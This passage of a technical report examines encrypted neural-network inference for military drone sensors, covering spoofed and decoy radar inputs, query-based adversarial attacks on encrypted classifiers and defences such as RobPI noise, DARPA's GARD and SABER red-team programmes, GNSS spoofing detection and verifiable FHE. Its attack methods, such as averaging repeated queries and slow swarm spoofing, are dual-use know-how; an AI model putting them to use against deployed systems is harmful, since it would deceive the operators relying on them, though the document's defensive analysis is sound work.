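The designer can prevent this by allowing enough bits for the largest possible sum, which is easy to calculate when inputs and weights are small integers. If a neuron has 100 inputs of up to 15 and weights of up to 7, the sum can reach 10,500 in either direction, which takes 15 bits. A full lookup table for 15 bits has 32,768 entries, compared with 16 for 4 bits, so each activation becomes much slower. Choosing the number of bits from sample data reduces computation, but the same problem can recur when an unusual input produces a sum outside the range seen in the samples.

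MPC usually has more room for large values. Many systems use 64-bit numbers with 16 bits for the fraction. Multiplying two of them doubles the length of the fraction until the servers shorten it again, which leaves room for products of up to about 2 billion. With exact ReLU, a jammed reading is unlikely to produce a value that large. With 32-bit numbers and a 12-bit fraction, the limit is only 128, so multiplying a value of 30 by a weight of 5 would wrap around. Some protocols also shorten products with a shortcut that occasionally gives a wildly wrong result. The chance of this is normally tiny but rises with the size of the number.

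Not every MPC system computes every ReLU exactly. Manino and colleagues point out that DELPHI, the hybrid system described earlier, replaces some ReLUs with quadratics to reduce communication. Those quadratics can produce outputs that grow out of control, as polynomial activations can in CKKS, so a buyer should ask which activations a system uses.

A TEE runs the original network, usually with *floating-point* numbers, which adjust their scale automatically. The common 32-bit format goes up to about 3 × 10³⁸, which no plausible sensor reading would exceed. The 16-bit format that many GPUs use for speed goes up to only 65,504, and larger results become a special value for infinity. Because the data are decrypted inside the TEE, its software can check for that value at every layer and reject the reading.

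## Does encryption protect against spoofed or adversarial inputs?

Encryption gives little protection against false inputs, because the drone encrypts whatever its sensor accepts. Clipping and certified ranges deal with readings that are too large, but a spoofed echo can be within the normal range. An encrypted network computes nearly the same function as its plaintext version, so the same false reading usually produces the same wrong answer.

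Unlike spoofing, which targets the sensor, an *adversarial input* targets the model. It is a real input, such as a photograph of a truck, that someone has altered slightly to make the network give the wrong label, for example by changing some pixels. Encryption can make adversarial inputs harder to design, but only for some attackers.

### A false reading, faithfully encrypted

Suppose a false echo leads the plaintext network to score "empty road" well above "tank". In a well-designed network, the errors from polynomial approximation and encryption are far too small to reverse that order, so the encrypted network gives the same wrong answer. In the gesture tests by Ahmed and colleagues, encryption changed the label of one recording in 600. None of the recordings contained a spoofed signal, but the encrypted network applies the same arithmetic to false and real echoes.

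The errors could matter when an adversarial input only just succeeds. An attacker who tunes an image on an unencrypted copy of the network may stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the top two scores almost tied. The encrypted network might then still give the right answer, though the attacker can prevent this by searching a little longer.

Encryption also rules out many existing defences because the server can't inspect an encrypted input for signs of tampering, as Xue, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Audit and Improve Robustness of Private Neural Networks on Encrypted Data*. With CKKS, attackers can look for inputs that cause an overflow as well as inputs that change the label.

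### How common is spoofing?

Satellite navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out or imitate them. Six countries around the Baltic told the UN's aviation agency that jamming and spoofing together had affected almost 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025, including more than a quarter of the region's flights in April.

The effect on drones is harder to measure. After a Russian attack on July 9, 2025, Ukraine's air force said it had shot down 296 of 728 drones and decoys, and that another 415 had vanished from radar or been stopped by jamming. Some of the 415 were probably decoys that ran out of fuel, so the number overstates what electronic warfare achieved.

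False coordinates can mislead a system even when its neural network works perfectly. If a drone is 2 kilometres from its recorded position, an encrypted classifier may correctly identify a tank, but the command post will mark the tank on the wrong road.

Radar spoofing can be electronic or physical. A transmitter can send a radar's own signal back slightly late, which looks like an echo from farther away, or a reflector can make a small object look like a large one. Decoys are now common in the war in Ukraine. In September 2025 NATO aircraft shot down drones that had entered Poland, and much of the wreckage came from Gerberas, cheap drones that Russia often uses as decoys.

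Cameras are vulnerable to dummy equipment, camouflage and patterns designed to confuse a particular model. DARPA (2019) describes a visually altered stop sign that a machine-learning system misclassified as a 45 mph speed limit sign. In the 2017 experiment behind this example, stickers on the sign caused a classifier to misclassify it in about 85% of video frames from a moving car. The researchers had full access to the classifier when they designed the stickers, and it was not driving the car.

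Armed forces rarely publish comparable figures for radars and cameras. According to DARPA's page for SABER, a programme that tests attacks on military AI, adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". But cruder methods may work. In 2024 the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that tyres laid on the wings of parked Russian aircraft made the planes hard for many computer-vision models to recognise.

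### A decoy in the weighted average

A decoy can do more harm in encrypted radar processing than in ordinary processing. For example, mmFHE estimates distance by averaging the range bins, weighting each by the square of its energy.

Suppose a real target is in bin 10, a decoy is in bin 40 and the other bins are empty. If both return the same energy, the estimate is

(10 × 1² + 40 × 1²) / (1² + 1²) = 25

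There is nothing in bin 25. If the decoy returns three times as much energy as the target, the estimate becomes

(10 × 1² + 40 × 3²) / (1² + 3²) = 37

which is also empty. The table gives the results for other strengths. These are calculations from the published formula, not experimental results.

| Decoy's energy, compared with the target's | Decoy's weight, compared with the target's | Estimated bin |
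|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.25 | 16 |
| Equal | 1 | 25 |
| Double | 4 | 34 |
| Triple | 9 | 37 |
| Ten times | 100 | 39.7 |

Ordinary software could report two objects, at 10 and 40. It couldn't determine which was real, but an operator would see that there were two. The weighted average would discard that information even without encryption, but the designers chose that formula to suit encryption.

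Weighting by a higher power of the energy moves the average closer to the strongest bin. With the fourth power, a decoy three times as strong would give an estimate of 39.6. Two equal echoes would still give 25 at any power.

A decoy could also corrupt the measurement of breathing and heartbeat. The server adds up the signals from all the bins, giving much more weight to the strong ones. If it weights each signal by the square of its energy, a decoy with three times the target's energy contributes about 16 times as much to the total, so the result mostly reflects the decoy's movement. Three of mmFHE's four designers also worked on VitalHide and PrivyWave, which inject such decoy signals to hide a person's vital signs from radar.

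### What encryption hides from an attacker

Encryption plausibly helps against adversarial inputs, because designing an effective one usually takes trial and error or detailed knowledge of the model. Encryption hides the readings and scores from outsiders, and in some systems it also hides the model. Without feedback, an attacker has to guess whether a change to the input brought the network closer to a mistake.

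How much this helps depends on who the attacker is.

| Attacker | What encryption hides | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone intercepting the radio link | The readings and the answers | Send the sensor false signals without seeing the scores |
| A member of the server's staff | The readings and the answers, but often not the model | Use the model's weights to design a misleading input |
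| Someone watching the drone | The scores | Change the scene and see whether the drone reacts |
| A captor who has only the public key | The answers | Submit false readings without learning the result |
| A client with the secret key | At most, the model's weights | Submit inputs and read every score |

Encryption is most useful against someone who can intercept data but has no other access. Another reason to keep the secret key at the command post is that a captor who can't decrypt the scores can't use them to improve an attack. That protection weakens if allies share the decrypted answers.

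The server's staff are a bigger problem because, in mmFHE, they have the network's weights. They can run the network without encryption on their own recordings and search for inputs that fool it, without needing to see the drone's data. Encrypting the model as well would prevent this.

An attacker without the weights can train a substitute network on similar data and use it to develop deceptive inputs. Inputs that fool one network often fool another trained for the same task, especially if both started from the same public model. According to DARPA's page on GARD, an earlier programme on deceptive inputs, attacks require "progressively less knowledge" of their target. Keeping the weights secret can therefore make an attack less reliable, but it is a weak defence on its own.

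### Attacking a network through its answers

In 2022 Xue and colleagues studied the most favourable case for an attacker, in which the attacker is a client who can submit images and decrypt the scores. They later gave the example of an ordinary user who wants a face-recognition network to identify them as an administrator. The encryption works as intended, but the client can still use the service to find the network's weaknesses.

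The attacker makes a small change to an image and checks the network's score for the correct label. If the score falls, the attacker keeps the change. If not, the attacker tries the opposite change, then moves on to a different one. An *untargeted* attack succeeds when the network gives any wrong answer, while a *targeted* attack must produce a particular wrong answer, which is usually harder.

Like many encrypted systems, the networks used squares instead of ReLU and *quantised* their values, which means rounding them to a limited set of numbers. Xue and colleagues report that a standard attack did about 80% worse on such a network than on an ordinary one. The difference looks smaller in their results table, where the same attack still reached its target on 74% of CIFAR-10 images, with a limit of about 300 queries per image.

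They then adapted the attack to these networks. The new version started with larger changes in broad patterns across the whole image, then made smaller changes in finer patterns.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Targeted success | Average queries | Untargeted success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.0% | 302 | 78.3% | 102 |
| Adapted | 94.2% | 202 | 94.4% | 100 |

The adapted attack needed about a third fewer queries to hit a chosen label. In 2022, Xue and colleagues claimed a reduction of at least 2.5 times, and in their 2026 paper on RobPI, a proposed defence, they claimed a reduction of three to eight times. The two papers report the same attack results, so the later one doesn't independently confirm the earlier one.

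If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the successful targeted changes averaged about 9% of the full range per value. Someone looking at an altered image might notice changes of that size, although the server couldn't.

The standard attack's difficulties were therefore poor evidence of robustness. Rounding can hide the effect of a small change. If a network rounds its inputs to the nearest 0.1, for example, changing a value from 0.51 to 0.53 leaves the scores unchanged, so the attacker learns nothing from them. Squaring also shrinks small numbers, turning 0.1 into 0.01. Both effects make it harder to find a misleading input by taking small steps, but an attacker can still find one by taking larger steps.

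### Adding noise to the scores

RobPI makes the attacker's feedback less reliable. Before returning the encrypted scores, the server adds a small random number to each. Xue and colleagues calculate how often this misleads an attacker who is comparing two queries. If a change to the image shifts a score by A, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the chance that the score appears to move in the wrong direction is

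½ − ½ erf(|A| / 2σ)

where erf is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1. With σ = 0.1, the value they used, a shift of 0.01 appears to go the wrong way 47% of the time, so the attacker might almost as well toss a coin. The same formula gives the chance that noise swaps the top two scores. If they are 0.5 apart, this happens about once in 5,000 times, so honest users rarely notice the noise.

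On CIFAR-10, 91.9% of targeted attacks failed against the version of RobPI that also added noise during training. Xue and colleagues describe this figure as the reduction in the attack's success rate, but it is the share of attacks that failed. Only 63.4% of untargeted attacks failed, so more than a third still produced a wrong answer.

| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered images | Targeted attacks that failed | Untargeted attacks that failed |
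|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the input | 72.9% | 39.2% | 2.0% |
| Noise in the input, with noisy training | 73.7% | 56.3% | 10.4% |
| Adversarial training | 67.9% | 86.2% | 49.1% |
| RobPI, noise in the scores | 74.1% | 88.0% | 56.2% |
| RobPI, with noisy training | 74.6% | 91.9% | 63.4% |

Adding noise to the input worked poorly as a defence because the squared activations shrank the noise before it reached the scores. *Adversarial training*, which includes misleading examples in the training data, was more effective but made the network less accurate on ordinary images. In 2022 Xue and colleagues said that encrypted inputs prevented this kind of training, but their later test shows that the owner can train the network in plaintext before deploying it.

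An attacker can reduce the noise by submitting the same image several times and averaging the scores. With three submissions per image, the share of targeted attacks that failed dropped from 91.9% to 83.5%. With five, it rose back to 92.0%, but only because a limit of about 300 queries let the attacker try just 60 changes.

Without a query limit, an attacker could remove much more of the noise by averaging. Reducing the noise to a tenth takes 100 submissions per image, so testing 100 changes would take 10,000 queries. That is about 80 minutes at 0.47 seconds per image, the fastest GPU result described earlier, or more than two weeks at 135 seconds per image. The owner should therefore limit queries as well as add noise.

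Xue and colleagues suggest using noise with a nonzero average, and report that this raised the averaging attack's failure rate to more than 90%. It is unclear why this should help, because if the server adds an extra 3 to every score, the 3 cancels out when the attacker subtracts one score from another.

RobPI doesn't protect against a one-off spoofed signal. An enemy who places a decoy in front of a radar isn't using the network's scores to guide a search, so RobPI's noise has no feedback to disrupt. If the decoy gives "empty road" a lead of 0.5, the noise changes that answer only about once in 5,000 times, just as it rarely changes a correct one. An attacker who designs an adversarial input on a substitute network also avoids the noise during the search, because the substitute's scores don't contain it.

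### Does randomness make a network robust?

The Secure Private Neural Network (SPNN) is an earlier defence project that combined homomorphic encryption with randomness. The company Charles River Analytics announced in 2019 that a Pentagon office had funded the project. Two of the company's engineers described the design in *Development of a Secure Private Neural Network Capability*, published in Mobility Engineering Technology, and proposed uses including robot navigation and surveillance.

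The system first trains a network on unencrypted, non-sensitive data, then finishes training on encrypted data. When a client submits an input, the system picks one of several sets of weights. The engineers say this kind of randomness hides the patterns that attackers exploit, "rendering attacks that leverage these trends ineffective", but they give no measurements to support the claim.

Charles River Analytics' *SPNN* says that encryption protects data against *white-box* attacks, in which the attacker can see inside the model. This refers to the privacy of the training and test data. The randomness is supposed to protect against misleading inputs, and the company offers it as a defence against *black-box* attacks, in which the attacker sees only inputs and outputs.

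Defences that rely on randomness have a poor record. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recently published defences and found that seven worked mainly by making the network's weaknesses harder to find. They completely broke six of the seven and partly broke the other. One of the broken defences randomly resized and padded each image, and another randomly switched off parts of the network. To attack these two, they averaged over many random choices to find changes to the image that worked for most of those choices.

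Those attackers had full access to the models, so the results don't directly disprove a claim about black-box attacks. Xue and colleagues' tests are closer to SPNN's situation because their attacker saw only the scores and the networks were of a type suited to encryption. In those tests, adding random noise to the input stopped just 2% of untargeted attacks. SPNN's random choice of weights might do better, but adversarial inputs often transfer between similar networks, so a single input could fool several variants and make the random choice irrelevant.

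Randomness can even help an attacker who can try repeatedly, as Keane Lucas and colleagues argued in 2023. If an altered image has a 10% chance of fooling a random defence, submitting it 20 times gives an 88% chance of at least one success. A defence without randomness would reject the same image every time.

*Randomised smoothing* is an exception because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. If that answer is far enough ahead, no change to the input below a certain size can alter the result, apart from a small chance of sampling error. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter used it to guarantee correct answers for 49% of ImageNet test images against small changes.

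Smoothing is compatible with encrypted inference because the client could add the noise before encryption and count the answers after decryption. But its guarantees were calculated from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which would take about 13 hours at 0.47 seconds per copy. A hundred copies would take 47 seconds but give a much weaker guarantee. The guarantee also does not cover a decoy, which changes the scene far more than the permitted amount.

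### What DARPA has built and is testing

DARPA began the GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) in 2019 to develop defences that would work against many kinds of attack. The programme produced public tools for testing defences, including Armory, a test environment in which researchers can run known attacks against a defence and vary the conditions (DARPA, 2021). Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside the programme.

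DARPA's GARD programme was due to wind down in the 2024 fiscal year. A DARPA official told DefenseScoop (2024) that the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against altered objects and added noise patterns, and had given some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. The official didn't say how many attacks the defences stopped, so this is better evidence of progress on tools than of robust military systems.

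SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) tests attacks under more realistic conditions than earlier research. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they had complete control over the data and access to the model. SABER will form a *red team*, a group that plays the enemy, to attack an autonomous ground vehicle and then a drone.

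The red team can combine physical objects, cyberattacks, electronic warfare and adversarial inputs. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation by the programme's manager, scores its effectiveness as

R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

For the ground vehicle, P is its average speed under attack divided by its normal speed. T and C are the time and cost of creating the attack, each adjusted to a common scale, and the three θ weights add up to one. If the weights are equal, T and C are both 0.5, and an attack halves the vehicle's speed, R is 2. An attack that cuts the speed to a quarter of normal, with T and C unchanged, raises R to 2.4. That is a 20% improvement, which is the programme's target for the third of four experiments on each vehicle.

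Bastian identifies eight points where an enemy could attack a military AI system, from the training data to the sensors and the finished model. Of these attacks, encrypted inference would help most against probing the model to extract information, but only when the attacker can't use the service as a client. It would do little against an enemy who manipulates the sensors or puts a misleading pattern in the scene. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian says earlier work has been "overly focused on the model" and has neglected the rest of the system.

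SABER's red-team tests could help to show how useful secrecy is. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team's access will range from full knowledge of the system to almost none. If its attacks work nearly as well with little information, hiding the model and its scores through encryption would add little protection. If they work much worse, encryption would have some value against outsiders, even though it can't recognise a false signal.

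SABER is still at an early stage. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. SABER's published plans don't mention encrypted networks. DARPA must approve any publication of results, so outsiders may never see the comparison between levels of access.

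## Which checks can catch false data without exposing it?

A server that receives only ciphertexts can't read its inputs to screen them for false data. Instead, the client can check the data before encrypting it, the server can calculate a warning score that only the client can read, or the client can check the answer after decrypting it.

A signature can show that a reading came from a particular device, and a proof can show that the server did the agreed calculation. Neither shows that the reading is true, so a false echo can pass both checks. Testing whether a reading is true requires comparing it with something else, such as another sensor, a map or a record of what is normal.

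### Authenticated satellite messages

A navigation satellite broadcasts a message giving its orbit and clock time, and the receiver works out its distance from the satellite by how long the signal took to arrive. Europe's Galileo system now lets civilian receivers check that the message is authentic through a free service, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA).

The satellite uses a secret key to calculate a short code, or *tag*, from the message. It broadcasts the message and tag first and discloses the key later. The receiver has both by then, so a forger who learns the key is too late to use it. The receiver recalculates the tag, compares it with the one it received, and traces the key back to a root key that Galileo has digitally signed. The service requires at least 40 bits of tag, so a random guess would succeed about once in a trillion attempts. The receiver's clock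 must be roughly right, or an attacker could pass off a message forged after the satellite disclosed the key.

According to the European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025), 95% of receivers that already hold the necessary keys get their first authenticated position within 130 seconds. Without any keys it can take six hours, so a unit should load them before take-off. Many receivers need only new software, according to ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026). ESA tested OSNMA receivers at Jammertest, an annual Norwegian trial with live jamming and spoofing. The receivers distinguished genuine messages from altered ones, but ESA gives no detection rate.

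OSNMA doesn't authenticate the signal's arrival time. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attacker can rebroadcast genuine messages with altered timing, and the tags will still match. A delay of one microsecond adds 300 metres to the apparent distance from a satellite.

Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service should help. The satellites encrypt part of the timing signal, and the receiver records short samples and checks them once the key is released, so it still warns of spoofing only after it has happened. Galileo began internal tests in December 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*, and the service was still in development in August 2026.

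The European Union considers both services insufficient for government needs and directs defence users to Galileo's restricted Public Regulated Service, which authenticates messages and timing in real time. OSNMA is therefore most relevant to cheap drones with civilian receivers.

### Comparing independent sensors

A spoofer who controls the satellite signal may not control the drone's other sensors. In *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information*, Liu and Papadimitratos (2025) compare satellite positions with those from Wi-Fi and mobile networks and with readings from motion sensors. Their software fits a smooth path to about the last 15 seconds of positions, subject to the measured speed and acceleration. It gives less weight to uncertain sources and raises an alarm if the satellite position is too far from the path.

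In simulated driving, the version that used only network positions flagged 81–96% of spoofed positions, with false-alarm rates of 5–15%. In real attacks on Android phones at Jammertest in 2024, it flagged only 36–54% at the same false-alarm rates. Adding the motion sensors improved detection by up to 32% in these attacks. The trial took place around a village where network positions were sparse, and they would probably be even sparser near a front line. A drone there would need another reference, such as camera images matched to stored pictures of the terrain.

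A 5% false alarm rate is a serious problem because, at one position per second, it means about 180 false alarms an hour. Waiting for three alarms in a row would cut that to about one every two hours if the errors were independent, but Liu and Papadimitratos did not test such a rule, and real errors tend to cluster. Their method also produces a corrected position, which makes a false alarm less harmful. During the real attacks, the full version reduced the median position error from 170 to 36 metres.

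Checking the distances between drones can't catch an attack that slowly shifts every drone's apparent position by the same amount, because those distances don't change. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (Park and Yoo, 2026) simulates such an attack. A detector that used only the distances raised the alarm 1.7% of the time, less than its normal false-alarm rate of 5%.

Some of the drones therefore need a reference outside the group, such as a camera that recognises landmarks. If the reference itself can drift at a rate γ, the slowest attack it can reliably reveal moves at

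v = 2γ / (1 − t/T)

where T is the length of the flight and t is the time at which the attack starts. If the reference drifts by up to 1 centimetre per second, and the attack starts 5 minutes into a 20-minute flight, v is 2.7 centimetres per second. An attacker who stays just below that speed can move the drones' apparent position by about 24 metres in the remaining 15 minutes. Sensor noise makes the limit somewhat worse, and an attacker who varies the speed may do better. Even so, an error of a few dozen metres is much less harmful than one of 2 kilometres.

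*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) similarly concludes that simple signal checks and sensor comparisons are light enough to run on board small drones but work less well against stealthy spoofing.

### Screening before encryption

With only one sensor, the client can still compare each reading with a record of normal ones. Liu and Papadimitratos make their final decision with Loda, a detector that learns from normal data and needs no examples of attacks. Loda combines the measurements in many random ways and makes a histogram of each combination. It then scores a new reading by

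score = −(1/k) × Σ log pᵢ

where k is the number of histograms and pᵢ is the share of normal data that falls in the same bar of histogram i. If the new reading typically falls in bars that hold 20% of the normal data, it scores about 1.6. If the bars hold only 0.1%, it scores 6.9. The method needs so little computation that the whole system can run in real time on a mobile device.

In mmFHE, the encrypted radar system, the client already subtracts averages and scales the data before encryption, so a detector like this could run at the same point. The client should also count how many readings it clips to prevent overflow, since a sudden rise in that count suggests jamming.

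This kind of screening catches static, saturation and abrupt changes. It will miss a decoy that looks like an ordinary vehicle, and it may reject a real target of a kind absent from the normal data. An operator who sets the threshold low enough to catch subtle spoofing will therefore lose some true readings.

Screening on the client doesn't show the server any data, but if a drone stops uploading whenever it detects spoofing, anyone watching the link can learn which spoofing attempts it detected. The drone can avoid this by continuing to send ciphertexts of the usual size at the usual times and marking the bad ones with an encrypted flag.

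### Signatures from the sensor

*Sensor attestation* protects the data between the sensor and the client, where malicious software could replace it. A chip in the sensor holds a secret signing key and signs each batch of readings together with a counter and the time. The client verifies the signature, and the counter stops an attacker from passing off an old recording as new. A common type of signature adds 64 bytes, less than 0.1% of the size of ten seconds of mmFHE's unencrypted data.

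Encryption makes the signature hard to use. The signature covers the exact numbers the sensor produced, so it no longer matches once the client subtracts averages and scales the data. The server also can't easily verify it under FHE, because that would take an enormous amount of computation. The client therefore has to verify the signature before processing the data, and everyone else has to trust the client.

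The sensor could instead process, encrypt and sign the data itself. This removes the need to trust a separate client but requires a much more powerful sensor.

A captor may be able to extract the signing key and sign invented readings, and a spoofer doesn't even need the key.

### Looking for anomalies under encryption

The server can also run an anomaly detector on the ciphertexts. *Homomorphic vs Functional Encryption in Intrusion Detection Systems for OT Networks* (Ndaw Berbres and Stenhammar, 2025) tested this on data from a small water-treatment plant in Singapore. Researchers had recorded the plant for 11 days and carried out 36 attacks on it during the last four. The detector was a two-layer neural network with a squared activation, trained on labelled examples of normal operation and attacks.

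In the CKKS version, the server runs the network on encrypted readings and returns an encrypted score, which the client decrypts. The other version uses *functional encryption*, which lets the server learn the result of one agreed calculation but nothing else about the data. Here the calculation is the squared distance between the plant's current readings, x, and their normal values, y:

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² − 2x·y + ‖y‖²

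The scheme can only multiply two lists entry by entry and add the products, so the client builds the squares into the lists. If the current readings are (3, 5) and the normal values are (2, 4), the client encrypts (34, −6, −10, 1) and the server holds an encrypted version of (1, 2, 4, 20). The result is 34 − 12 − 40 + 20 = 2, the squared distance between the readings and the normal values. The server feeds these distances into an ordinary neural network.

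| | No encryption | CKKS | Functional encryption, 44 distances | Functional encryption, one distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection score (AUC) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Client's encryption time | — | 3.6 ms | 18.8 ms | 1.6 ms |
| Server's time | 0.2 ms | 54 ms | 102 ms | 10 ms |
| Traffic per record | 176 bytes | 365 kB | 4 kB | 344 bytes |
| Who sees the result | Server | Client | Server | Server |

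The AUC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack record a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Encryption with CKKS did not change the AUC, so an encrypted detector can be about as good as an ordinary one. Accuracy at the chosen alarm threshold fell from 93.1% to 91.8%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have been 88% accurate, because 88% of the records were normal.

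Functional encryption needs far less bandwidth than CKKS and lets the server raise the alarm itself, but it reveals some information to the server. Using 44 separate distances reveals how far each sensor is from its normal value at every moment, which could reveal much of what the plant is doing. A single combined distance reveals less but detects attacks less well.

Encrypting with CKKS produced about 2,000 times as much traffic as sending the data unencrypted, partly because each record filled only a few dozen of the ciphertext's 4,096 slots. If a radar already uploads encrypted data, the server could calculate an anomaly score from the same ciphertexts, so only the returned score would add traffic. The network was trained on known attacks and might miss a new kind. A result from a water plant is also weak evidence of how well such a detector would recognise a radar decoy.

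### Did the server do the right calculation?

*Verifiable FHE* lets the client check that the server did the agreed calculation. One approach, *DataSeal* (Santriaji, Xue and colleagues, 2024), adapts checksums that engineers already use to catch hardware errors. Suppose the client's data are the rows (3, 1) and (1, 5), and the server multiplies them by a matrix of weights with rows (8, 3) and (7, 2). The correct results are (31, 11) and (43, 13).

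A simple checksum adds a third row to the data, (4, 6), which is the sum of the first two. After the multiplication, this row becomes (74, 24), which should equal the sum of the other two results. This catches accidental errors but not a clever attacker. If the server adds 1 to the first number in the data and 1 to the first number in the checksum, the rows still add up.

DataSeal uses secret weights instead. If the client chooses 2 and 7, the checksum row is 2 × (3, 1) + 7 × (1, 5) = (13, 37), which becomes (363, 113) after the multiplication. The client decrypts everything and confirms that 2 × 31 + 7 × 43 = 363 and 2 × 11 + 7 × 13 = 113. If the server again adds 1 to both the 3 and the checksum's 13 before multiplying, the first entry of the checksum comes out as 371, but the client expects 2 × 39 + 7 × 43 = 379. The server would have had to add 2 to the 13 to escape detection, but it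 doesn't know the weight.

An attacker could still double every row undetected, because the doubled checksum would match the doubled results. DataSeal therefore adds another row, a secret multiple of the checksum, and the client calculates in advance what that row should become.

In tests on two image networks, DataSeal added about 5% to the server's computing time on the smaller network and 1% on the larger. Running FHE inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) more than doubled the time, and it also requires the client to trust whoever supplies the expected fingerprint of the software. A method based on message authentication codes was 8.5 times slower than FHE alone on the larger network. In a separate comparison, *zero-knowledge proofs*, which prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, made the server's work about 600 times longer.

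DataSeal's low cost comes with strict conditions:

- It verifies one operation at a time, so the client has to check and re-encode the data between layers. That means many more messages over a link that an enemy may be jamming.
- The client must know the model's weights, which rules out a model that its owner wants to keep secret.
- Santriaji and colleagues tested it with BGV, which gives exact answers. CKKS introduces small errors, so the client would have to accept near matches, and small changes by the server might then pass.

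The method also saves work only when the client sends many rows at once. To predict the final row, the client has to multiply one list by the weight matrix. If the input is a single list of readings, that is as much work as computing the layer itself.

In *SONNI*, Sperling and Kulkarni (2025) propose a way to check the results that keeps the model secret even if the client and server work together to steal it. On a network with 32,000 weights, the check reduced the amount of data the server could process in one batch by 0.2%, and they estimate the chance of a privacy failure at about 10⁻²⁸.

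A cruder option is to mix in test recordings whose answers the client already knows. Encryption helps because the server can't tell which inputs are tests. If one input in 20 is a test, the client will soon catch a server that fakes every answer, but has only a 5% chance of catching one that fakes a single answer.

None of these methods examines whether the input was true. They would confirm that the server correctly classified a decoy as a tank.

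### Checking the decrypted answer

As a last check, the client can compare the decrypted score with a limit, which takes little computation. In the water-plant tests, decrypting a score took 0.28 milliseconds, and the comparison takes far less. The limit catches the absurd scores that a damaged ciphertext or an overflow can produce. The client can also compare answers over time to catch impossible changes, such as a truck moving 2 kilometres in a second.

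This check can't catch a wrong answer that looks reasonable, such as "empty road" when a tank is under camouflage. The client should avoid telling the server which answers it rejected, since that can leak information about the encryption noise. The random noise that some servers add to discourage repeated queries also makes small inconsistencies harder to spot.

### One spoofed drone, seven checks

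Suppose a drone sends encrypted radar data to an ally's server. An enemy leaves the radar alone but gradually shifts the drone's satellite-derived position by 2 kilometres over ten minutes. The command post would then mark a correctly identified tank on the wrong road.

The enemy could do this by inventing navigation messages or by rebroadcasting genuine ones with altered timing.

| Check | Invented messages | Genuine messages, altered timing |
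|---|---|---|
| OSNMA | Detects them | Misses the attack |
| Comparison with terrain images | Should detect the shift | Should detect the shift |
| Anomaly detection on the client | May notice odd signal strength | May notice odd signal strength |
| Sensor attestation | Passes, because the receiver did calculate that position | Passes, for the same reason |
| Anomaly detection on the encrypted radar data | Passes, because the radar data are normal | Passes, for the same reason |
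| Proof of the server's calculation | Passes, because the calculation was correct | Passes, for the same reason |
| Check on the decrypted answer | Fails to notice, unless the tank appears somewhere impossible, such as a lake | Fails to notice, with the same exception |

The comparison with terrain images works in both cases because the shift averages more than 3 metres per second, about 100 times the limit in the earlier example. At night or over water, the images might be useless, and the drone would have to rely on its motion sensors, whose errors build up over time. Authenticated encryption would not help either, since it protects only the radio link.

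If the enemy had used a radar decoy instead, OSNMA would not have helped, and the best check would have been a camera or heat sensor pointed at the same spot. For both attacks, the check most likely to work runs on the drone before encryption.

### When is encrypted offloading still worth it?

A client that can screen its data well may also be able to run the model. On Ndaw Berbres and Stenhammar's desktop computer, encrypting one record took about 17 times as long as running the whole detector on it in plaintext. Offloading the detector would save the client no work, as with mmFHE's small network.

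Encryption time depends mainly on the amount of data, while the time to run a network depends on the network's size. Offloading therefore saves the client work only when the network is large compared with its input. But networks too large for a drone's computer can take hours to run under encryption, so they are better suited to analysing archived data than to use during a flight.

Encrypted offloading makes more sense when the model's owner won't let the model leave the server. The drone can carry a small, unclassified detector to screen for jamming and spoofing, while the secret network on the server identifies the targets. DataSeal needs the client to know the weights, so the owner would have to rely on test recordings or a method like SONNI instead.

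Checking data under encryption may also be worthwhile when the data come from several countries. A client can compare only its own sensors, but a server could compare encrypted readings from allies who won't show them to each other. If two radars report the same aircraft at (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), the server can calculate the squared distance between them, (x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)², under CKKS using a single multiplicative level. The allies could hold shares of the secret key, as the satellite operators did in the collision-avoidance system, and together decrypt only that result. A large distance would mean that at least one radar was wrong, but a small one would be weaker evidence that both were right, because a spoofer might have deceived both.
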